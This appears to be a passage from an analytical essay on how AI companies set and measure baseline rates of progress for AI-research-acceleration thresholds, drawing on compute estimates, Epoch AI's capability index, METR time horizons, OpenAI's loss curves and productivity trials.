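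The old trend would have put the largest training run at about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, at least 18 times what most Claude models used. This gap exposes a mismatch in the 35x baseline, because Anthropic defined its threshold by the world's *most capable* model but took the 4.2x from the world's *largest* models. The two were close enough when GPT-4 came out but have since diverged. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

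Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the most capable model of mid-2026 took 10²⁶, training computation had grown only 1.6x a year since GPT-4. The 10²⁶ figure may be too low, because Kaplan's statement covers *most* Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, notes that the biggest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, and considers 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable. Even that would mean growth of only about 2.3x a year. At that rate, doubling Anthropic's baseline would require software progress about three times as fast as in 2018–2024.

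Kaplan's correction also shows how unreliable outside estimates are for recent models. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, a factor of four. An error of that size at the end of a one-year measurement changes the multiplier by log 4 / log 35.28, or 0.39, enough to raise it from 1.6 to 2. Over a six-year baseline, the same error changes the rate by only about 6%. Bad estimates of computation therefore have little effect on long baselines, but they can distort both the current rate and a one-year baseline.

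The effect of overestimating computation also depends on the method. An assessor who multiplies that estimate by a separate estimate of algorithmic gains will overstate total progress. One who instead measures total progress with a capability index, then subtracts the contribution of computing power, will get the total right but attribute some of the software progress to chips, and could wrongly conclude that spending explains an acceleration.

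### Thresholds on software progress alone

One way to avoid these problems is to leave training computation out of the baseline. Davidson proposed this in his 2023 talk, a year before Anthropic adopted a threshold for AI research. His slides, *AI accelerating AI progress*, set the danger threshold at AI that could make software progress at least three times as fast. By software progress he meant improvement from any source other than more computation, so it included data, prompting and the tools around a model.

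Davidson also wanted an earlier warning when software progress reached twice its 2020–2023 rate, so that a company made three years' worth of progress in under 18 months. The company would use surveys and randomised trials among its staff to check that AI was responsible. A separate warning would cover a sudden jump, where a new model could do a wide range of research tasks before any acceleration showed up in the data. The company should pause if either warning appeared before it had protective measures in place.

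With training computation growing 4.2x a year, Davidson's 3x danger threshold corresponds to an overall multiplier of 2.2 on Anthropic's baseline, and his 2x warning threshold to 1.6. In an ordinary year, the danger threshold is therefore slightly higher than Anthropic's doubling. Unlike Anthropic's threshold, it requires the same software progress even when spending on training rises or falls sharply.

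But computing power still affects software progress through experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45. Under this formula, a company with unchanged labour could triple its software progress by running experiments on 11.5 times as much computing power. The figure is for the short run, and experimental budgets were already growing in the baseline years, so only an unusually fast increase would count as a speedup. Even so, a surge in spending can push software progress past a threshold without help from AI.

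The effects of AI and of growth in computing power are hard to separate because they are linked. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. When he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic falls below half, compared with METR's tentative 80%. Someone could reasonably object that AI deserves part of the credit for the effect of chips bought because of it.

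Slower growth in computing power would also distort the measured speedup. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in computing power, and derive that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in computation. If growth in computation slowed from 4.2x to 2x a year, all progress would eventually fall to about 48% of its old rate. AI would then have to double software progress just to keep it at the baseline pace, and that doubling would not count toward a threshold of 2x or 3x. Their model assumes that runaway software progress cannot happen, so it probably exaggerates how much software progress depends on computing power, but some dependence seems hard to avoid.

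A software threshold also needs the same measurement method for both periods, and published estimates of algorithmic progress differ in what they measure. Epoch AI's older estimate, about 3x a year, covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI reports that its newer estimates are higher but broadly consistent with earlier ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x a year for 2023–2025, including post-training. Compared with the 8.4x in Anthropic's baseline, that range would imply a software multiplier of 1.3 to 1.9. But the comparison isn't sound, because the MIRI analysis measures the compute needed to match a level that other developers have already reached, which tends to fall faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier.

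Some algorithmic gains also get larger as training runs grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so it credits the new algorithms with a gain of 3.3x. If it used the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones might need just 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of 2.5x. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the apparent software progress came from the larger run.

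Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, and computing power grows little in that time. A baseline covering many years has a bigger problem, because it may include the Transformer's replacement of an older design, the LSTM, in 2017–2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, so part of the software growth in such a baseline may come from growth in computing power. That would make a present rate measured over a few months look too slow. Companies could reduce the distortion by testing new algorithms at the old scale, as in Davidson's second calculation, and he asks them to publish the results.

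## How changes in the trend alter the baseline rate

A baseline rate is an average, so it describes the pace of the baseline period well only if progress was fairly steady. Suppose an index rises 8 points a year in the first half of the period and 16 in the second half. The average is 12 points a year, which matches neither half. Twice the baseline is then 24 points a year, which is three times the first half's rate but only one and a half times the second half's.

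AI progress seems to have sped up during 2024, which makes that year an awkward baseline. Yet every policy that specifies dates for its baseline ends the period in 2024, and OpenAI's uses only that year.

### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a trend break in its capability index, using 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record and fitted two straight lines that met at a single date. Of the 5,000 dates it tried, 8 April 2024 fit best. The record rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

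Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also applied two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the break, by ratios of 13.5 and 5.7 to 1. The size and date of the break are much less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3x to 3.1x, and its interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024.

Taking the fitted lines at face value, the baseline depends heavily on which side of the break it covers:

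| Baseline period | Average, points a year | Twice the baseline | Five times the baseline | Multiplier at the pace since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 1.85 |
| December 2021 to December 2024 | 10.0 | 20.1 | 50.2 | 1.54 |
| 2024 alone | 13.6 | 27.1 | 67.8 | 1.14 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 | 30.9 | 77.3 | 1.00 |

Anthropic's first baseline period ended in "early 2024", just before the break in the trend. Its shorter wording of February 2026, "2018 – 2024", could include almost nine months after the break. Over the part of the period that the index covers, including those months raises the threshold by a fifth.

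The actual scores for 2024 rose less evenly than the fitted lines. The record gained 16.5 points that year, from 125.8 to 142.3. The last 5.9 points came from OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December. If o1 had come out three weeks later, the year's gain would have been 10.6 points, and five times the 2024 pace would have been 53 points a year instead of 82. The year before was even less typical. The record rose by less than one point from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so almost any later progress would count as a doubling of that pace.

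### Other ways to draw the trend

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration still appears under other assumptions about the shape of the trend. It compared eight curves, including a single straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It fitted them to four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon, the index for mathematics, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code.

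Epoch AI also selected the data in four ways:

- only the models that set a record
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily record that rises gradually between releases, so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to the earlier models and measured how well it predicted the following six months.

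Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, however it selected the data. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on those three. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But on any single measure, several steadily accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

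WeirdML showed no acceleration. Recent training has not focused on that kind of task, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

A baseline period that contains a one-off jump counts the jump as ordinary progress, even though it belongs to neither the old pace nor the new one. Epoch AI has also cautioned that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint. In that case the old pace has no end date, and moving the baseline period later always raises the baseline rate. Anthropic's current rule, which uses the fastest extended rate without significant help from AI, would then always select the last stretch before that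 help became significant.

In a more recent estimate that uses separate trend lines, Epoch AI finds that the record has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This gives a multiplier of 2.3, enough to pass a twofold threshold based on the non-reasoning rate. The rate of 6 is lower than the earlier 8.3 partly because the non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4 and so excludes the seven-point rise from GPT-3.5.

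The recent trend may now be steeper. On 30 November 2026, Ivanov cited Epoch AI's figure as 16.6 points a year in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The figure is probably higher because it includes newer models, and it is 2.0 times the old rate of 8.3. But individual scores are too uncertain to measure a change over a few months. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, spans more than six points, or nearly half a year's progress at 14 points a year.

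### The time horizon as a baseline

METR's time horizon data start in 2019, so they cover most of 2018–2024. The doubling time fell from about seven months to four, a multiplier of 1.75, which is just short of a twofold threshold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's updated data, estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, which meets the threshold exactly. Epoch AI's analysis of the time horizon found a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

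Averaging over the whole record would hide the change in trend. Globaia traces METR's time horizon from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. This is about 15 doublings, or one every five to six months, which is faster than the old trend and slower than the new one.

The old trend also rests on very little early data. In the version that Epoch AI analysed, only GPT-2 and GPT-3 date from before 2023. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, but the interval around it extends up to about eight. A straight line from GPT-2 to GPT-4 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months if GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and 7.5 months if it was eight. Dividing these by a recent doubling time of four months gives a multiplier of 1.4 or 1.9.

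In January 2026, METR expanded the set of tasks in its test but re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models (METR, 2026). It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. A multiplier that compares today's models with those from 2019–2022 therefore mixes two versions of the test, although the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

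The present rate is hard to measure as well. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The longest of these tasks would take a person about 30 hours, but Todd estimated a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours for Claude Mythos. The time horizon can therefore supply a baseline for the early years, but it is no longer a good measure of how fast the newest models are improving.

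### Reasoning models as the proposed cause

Epoch AI links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. Several changes arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so Epoch AI doesn't attribute the acceleration to any one of them.

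The first reasoning models came out five months after the best-fitting break and a few weeks after the end of its 90% interval. One likely reason for the gap is that Epoch AI's two lines had to meet, so they could not represent a sudden jump in September and the steeper line had to begin earlier. The data may also have contributed. Epoch AI's first dataset gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024, while the newer one separates a May version, at 127.2, from a September version, at 132.7.

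If reasoning models were the cause, a human discovery nearly doubled the field's pace. A company that sets its threshold at twice the rate before April 2024 would already be at 1.85 times that rate before AI had sped up any research, and a further 8% increase would cross the threshold. An attribution condition prevents this false alarm, but the assessor has to decide how much of the present pace people would have achieved without AI. Anthropic's no-AI baseline requires the same judgement. If people could have sustained the reasoning-model pace on their own, that pace belongs in the baseline, and the doubled rate is about 31 points a year instead of 17.

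The acceleration may also have reached different companies at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that continued into 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 break came from OpenAI, which sped up and took over the record. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Many people credit coding agents for this second break, but nobody credited them for the first, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist suggests that the acceleration METR examined at Anthropic may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

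Under this account, Anthropic's pace is about twice its own earlier pace but much less than twice the pace that the industry's best models reached in 2024. Whether Anthropic has crossed a twofold threshold could then depend on whether the baseline is the company's or the industry's. In a small example, Todd reports that Claude Mythos made about six months of progress in two months by the trend in Anthropic's own index, but was on trend in Epoch AI's. He guessed that the two indexes test different skills. A reader replied that both comparisons use Anthropic's scores, and that the second only converts them to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Much of the difference may therefore come from whose earlier models set the trend.

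The timing of the second break isn't enough to determine its cause. Reinforcement learning and better coding agents could both have contributed, and researchers can use an Anthropic model that benefits from one to help improve the other.

### The missing index scores for 2018–2021

Epoch AI normally leaves models from before 2023 out of its index because they have too few benchmark results. For its analysis of the trend break, it accepted older models with as few as three results. It still had only two data points from 2019 and 2020, so it started the data in December 2021. Many of the scores from before 2023 have very wide error margins.

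Nobody can therefore measure the 2018–2024 baseline on this index. Almost four of the six years in Anthropic's original period are missing, as are nearly two years of Google DeepMind's 2020–2024 period. An assessor who assumes a rate for the missing years can get very different results:

| Assumed rate, early 2018 to December 2021 | Six-year average | Multiplier at the pace since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
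| 4 points a year | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 8.3 points a year | 8.3 | 1.85 |
| 12 points a year | 10.7 | 1.4 |

Progress is well past a twofold threshold under the first assumption and far below it under the last. An assessor could avoid guessing by starting the baseline in December 2021, but this would change the period set in the policy. Effective compute and the time horizon have longer records, but either might give a different multiplier than the index would have.

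### The loss curves published in 2026

OpenAI has a continuous record of pretraining loss, the error in predicting unseen text, from GPT-3.5 onward. Loss is usually measured as log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower values mean better predictions.

Pachocki published OpenAI's record on 22 November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The same article says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to the data, leaving out an internal model. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which gives the multiplier of about seven.

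The baseline in this calculation has the same problem as the index baselines, because it averages a steep fall and a long plateau. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Loss can hardly have changed after GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A baseline that started with GPT-4 would have a rate near zero, so the multiplier would be enormous.

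The plateau also allows an explanation of the 2026 fall in loss that doesn't involve AI research assistants. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the default explanation. If it is right, the 2026 fall should be attributed to work done over the whole period since early 2024. Averaged from February 2024 to November 2026, loss fell by about 0.059 a year, only 2.7 times the 2022–2025 average.

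The measurements are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI used a small set of test text, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models split text into pieces. Because the test text is OpenAI's own code, more emphasis on code in training could also have exaggerated the fall. Ivanov found that the choice between code and other text made little difference for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

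Equal falls in loss may not be equal amounts of progress either, because text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove. This sets a floor on loss, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the floor's unknown value among the problems that OpenAI acknowledges. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is 1.9 times as large as the fall from 0.99 to 0.91. If the floor were 0.6, the loss that models could still remove would have shrunk from 0.39 to 0.31 and then to 0.16. Measured on a logarithmic scale of this removable loss, the second fall would be 2.9 times as large as the first.

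Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. The two companies' loss levels are hard to compare because their models split text differently and their test data may differ. An assessor can still compare each company's current slope with its own earlier slope.

### Why loss and capability indexes disagree

A model can improve greatly after pretraining without any change in its loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the 22-point difference, which equals about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year, came from reinforcement learning. The index therefore rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat.

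A simplified formula relates the two multipliers. Let *w* be the share of index progress in the baseline period that came from falling loss, and suppose that progress from all other sources continues at its old pace:

*m*(index) = (1 − *w*) + *w* × *m*(loss)

Ivanov's results allow an estimate of *w* for open-weight models. He compared 19 reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that scores rose 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss. The best open-weight scores rose 13.3 points a year overall, so falling loss accounted for about 48% of the progress. At that share, a 7.1-fold acceleration in loss would give a multiplier of 3.9 on the index. But loss contributed much less to OpenAI's progress before 2026. If its share was 10%, the same acceleration in loss would give a multiplier of only 1.6.

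Even that would be a noticeable break, and neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a matching one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation, published by METR on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output. A reasoning model can write at length before it answers a benchmark question, so its score depends partly on how much that writing helps, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, which it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

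## AI assistance already present in the baseline period

An index can accurately measure the pace of research in a baseline period without showing how much of that pace came from AI. If AI was already speeding up research in those years, twice the baseline is more than twice the pace people would have reached without AI.

### Correcting the multiplier

Suppose AI assistance multiplied the rate of progress in the baseline period by a factor *a*. Without that assistance, the rate would have been *r*(baseline) / *a*. A measured multiplier of *m* over the baseline rate is therefore a multiplier of *m* × *a* over the rate without AI.

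If AI made progress 10% faster in the baseline period, *a* is 1.1, so a 2x threshold measured against that period is 2.2x the no-AI pace, and a 5x threshold is 5.5x. If *a* is 1.75, the same thresholds are 3.5x and 8.75x the no-AI pace. A company that wants to catch a doubling over the no-AI pace should therefore act when the measured multiplier reaches 1.82 if *a* is 1.1, or 1.14 if *a* is 1.75.

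The corrected figure is not AI's contribution today. It compares today's pace with the no-AI pace of the baseline period, which may have changed since then as companies hired people and bought chips, or as ideas got harder to find. If *n* is the rate of progress without AI, then:

*m* × *a*(baseline) = *a*(now) × *n*(now) / *n*(baseline)

Suppose measured progress is twice as fast as in the baseline period (*m* = 2), when AI was already multiplying progress by 1.1 (*a* = 1.1). If people alone would now progress 30% faster than they would have then, AI is multiplying today's progress by (2 × 1.1) / 1.3, or about 1.7. If people alone would now be 20% slower, AI is multiplying it by 2.75. Anthropic's no-AI wording of April 2026 concerns only *a*(now), while a fixed baseline gives only *m*.

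### How much AI helped in 2024

Anthropic's records show little sign of AI help before 2025. According to the company, Claude accounted for a low single-digit percentage of merged code until February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Engineers could already ask a chatbot for short snippets, but whatever time that saved, code per engineer did not begin to climb until 2025.

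METR ran a randomised trial with slightly newer tools between February and June 2025. It paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The developers already knew their code well, so a researcher writing a quick experiment from scratch might have gained more from the same tools.

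Self-reported estimates are higher. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Such estimates tend to be too high, and AI tools were weaker in 2024 than in March 2025, so 1.3x is a generous estimate for 2024.

Even if AI sped up researchers by 1.3x, overall progress would speed up by much less. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so it would be 1.16 times as fast. Software made up about 60% of Anthropic's original baseline, so overall progress would be 1.09 times as fast. A value of 1.1 for *a* is therefore near the top of the plausible range for 2024. For 2018–2024 as a whole, *a* should be closer to 1, because AI offered researchers little help in most of those years.

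### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic's article is slightly inconsistent about the baseline for its reported eightfold rise in code per engineer. It first compares current output with 2021–2025, but later with 2024. Output was already 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of 2025, so including that year would raise the baseline and lower the multiple.

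METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, which corresponds to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction in time to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

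METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks where METR had forbidden it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some participants ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task took.

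*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looks for larger effects in the same data. The speedup was 6% on average, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. But the reanalysis can't include tasks that developers didn't submit.

Estimates that don't need a control group are much higher:

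- In METR's survey, the median respondent thought that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and made them three times as fast.
- In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.
- METR (2026) also used an AI judge to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts. For seven members of its technical staff, the time saved came to between 1.5x and 13x, but only on tasks that they had chosen to give to Claude Code.

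Much of the gap between these numbers and the trials comes from changes in what people work on. A researcher with an AI agent may build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, but they would never have spent a week on it. *My picture of the present in AI* therefore estimates how much faster people would have to work before they would give up their AI tools, and arrives at about 1.6x for engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2026. If people instead guess how long their current tasks would take without AI, the answer might be anywhere from 3x to 20x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that Anthropic did not make clear which of these quantities it meant by its fourfold figure.

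*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that before June 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output". OpenAI did not describe it that way, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure covers only running time. Time an agent spends on a failed approach still counts towards the total.

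OpenAI's other figures also suggest that agents still depend heavily on people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since January 2025, but OpenAI had also bought much more computing power to run them on.

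### What eight times as much code implies

Lines of code, agent hours and time saved all describe the work that goes into research. Estimating *a* requires working out how much extra progress that work produces. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tries to estimate this for Anthropic's eightfold rise in code.

Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which a researcher's output is code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*). Kwa sets *β*, the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, at one half. If AI helps only with code, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or 2.83. This is equivalent to making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything.

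The estimate barely changes with how easily code can substitute for other work, because researchers can reallocate their time. If the two are strong complements, extra code is of little use alone, so researchers would shift time into planning and analysis. They would have to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code in the few hours left, and the time freed for other work would still raise output 2.75 times. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend most of their day coding. They would then need to code only about five times as fast to produce that much code, and their output would rise 2.91 times.

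The assumption that all code is equally useful matters more. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that important experiments depend on, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 2.3x to 2.7x. AI may also write more lines for the same result. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Using a middle value of 1.83 puts Anthropic's real increase in code at 4.4x and the speedup of researchers at about 2x. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5x and notes that any help with work other than coding would raise this estimate.

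Others at METR disagree. One colleague objected that the argument fails if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. There would then be only about 2.5 times as much useful code, which implies a speedup of 1.6x. Readers added that much of the new code may go into products such as Claude Code, which earn money but don't improve the next model. They also questioned Kwa's assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly. Kwa treats the increase in code as evidence that the code is valuable, but people may write more of it because it has become easy and enjoyable, or because their employer counts it.

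The share of code that AI writes is also hard to interpret. Redwood Research published a guess that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader replied that this would require companies to accept much lower-quality code, since developers remain responsible for what they submit. Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. The estimates measure the size of changes better than line counts do, but they don't establish whether the changes were worth making.

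Kwa's last step accounts for computing power. In Greenblatt's formula, a 2.83x speedup of researchers makes research progress 1.77 times as fast, which gives a value of about 1.75 for *a*. Kwa estimates that doubling research progress would take a speedup of about 3.5x. This is lower than Cotra's range of 4x to 9x because Kwa doesn't separate out the part of progress that comes from larger training runs. With software at 60% of total progress, the 1.77x speedup in research progress becomes a 1.46x speedup in total progress.

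### Estimates by year

The same steps give a value of *a* for each quarter in which Kwa reports Anthropic's output. The table shows these values, calculated without adjusting the reported code output and on the assumption that AI gave no help before 2025.

| Period | Code per person | Researcher speedup | *a* for software progress | *a* for all progress | 2x means | 5x means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
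| 2021–2024 | 1x | 1x | 1 | 1 | 2x | 5x |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.29 | 1.17 | 2.3x | 5.9x |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.62 | 1.37 | 2.7x | 6.9x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 1.77 | 1.46 | 2.9x | 7.3x |

These are probably overestimates. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the effect on all progress at only 1.15x to 1.2x in April 2026. If Anthropic had only 2.5 times as much real code, as one objection holds, the effect for the second quarter is 1.17x. A reasonable range for all progress in the first half of 2026 is therefore about 1.2 to 1.5, with 1.75 as a high value suited to a threshold on software progress alone. For 2025 as a whole, *a* was probably about 1.1, since code output started the year near its old level.

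The correction is therefore small for the dated baselines in company policies, which all end in 2024, but larger for more recent periods. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and half of those months fall in 2025. If *a* averaged 1.05 over that period, a measured doubling would be 2.1 times the no-AI pace. If a company now reset its baseline to the first half of 2026, a 2x threshold would correspond to between 2.4 and 3 times the no-AI pace.

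### How a trailing baseline absorbs acceleration

A trailing baseline understates the total speedup from AI, because each new baseline period contains more help from AI than the last. If the pace of progress grows by 50% a year, comparing each year with the previous one always gives a multiplier of 1.5. Against a fixed baseline at the start, the multiplier after *t* years is 1.5^*t*, which reaches 2 after 1.7 years (log 2 / log 1.5), 5 after 4.0 years and about 58 after ten years.

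The multiplier in this example falls further, to 1.22, if the threshold is worded to compare a company's present pace with its average over the twelve months just ended, because that average includes recent months that were nearly as fast. Whichever comparison the company uses, a 2x threshold on a trailing baseline detects sudden jumps but misses an acceleration that builds up over several years.

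If the company publishes every yearly ratio, outsiders can multiply them to calculate the fixed multiplier. Four yearly ratios of 1.5, for example, give about 5.1. Errors multiply too, so if each ratio were 10% too high, the product would be 46% too high. But a trailing comparison uses models that developers have tested on the same recent benchmarks, and it avoids the missing scores of 2018–2021.

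News reports can accidentally turn a fixed comparison into a trailing one. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's estimate was relative to the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

### What a baseline should detect

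A fixed baseline is the better guide to how fast the world has to adapt. If progress is twice as fast as in the baseline period, then in the two years a government might need to write a rule, models will improve by as much as they once did in four. This is true whether the speedup came from AI researchers, a human discovery or more chips. The same applies to companies that patch software against AI-assisted attacks and to researchers who test each new model for safety.

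Counting only AI's contribution can hide much of that change. Kwa considers a company whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while its researchers become 3.52 times as fast. AI alone would double research progress, just enough to meet a 2x threshold. Kwa calculates that AI and the extra computing power together would make research 5.1 times as fast by then. The true figure would be lower, because the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but people outside the company would still face much more than a doubling.

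The case for a no-AI baseline is that only AI's contribution to research can create a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. A spending surge or a discovery such as reasoning models can raise the pace of research once without leading to another rise. A company watching for a feedback loop therefore needs to know how much AI is adding, even in a year when the overall pace is flat.

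Nobody can observe the no-AI rate any more. Comparing work with and without AI became difficult within a year. In METR's second trial, many developers would no longer do half their work without AI for $50 an hour. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, or fixed tasks that participants can't choose. These could restore a control group for individual tasks, but no company is likely to run its research without AI for months to see how far its models improve.

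It isn't clear what "without AI" should now mean. OpenAI reports that fewer people now come to the office hours of several teams that used to help researchers with technical problems, and that one team has stopped holding them. If the company lost its agents tomorrow, its researchers might work more slowly than in 2024, because it has reorganised around the tools. A company that had never had them would have kept the human help, and might have hired more people. The no-AI rate is therefore lower, and *a* larger, if we imagine taking the tools away tomorrow than if we imagine a company that never had them.

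Published judgements about 2026 already depend on such choices. In April, Anthropic said that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling its overall pace. By August, it considered its research significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Even with eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and data, METR could only tentatively guess that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs. Outsiders could track that share over time, but they would still need a model like Kwa's to convert it into a speedup.

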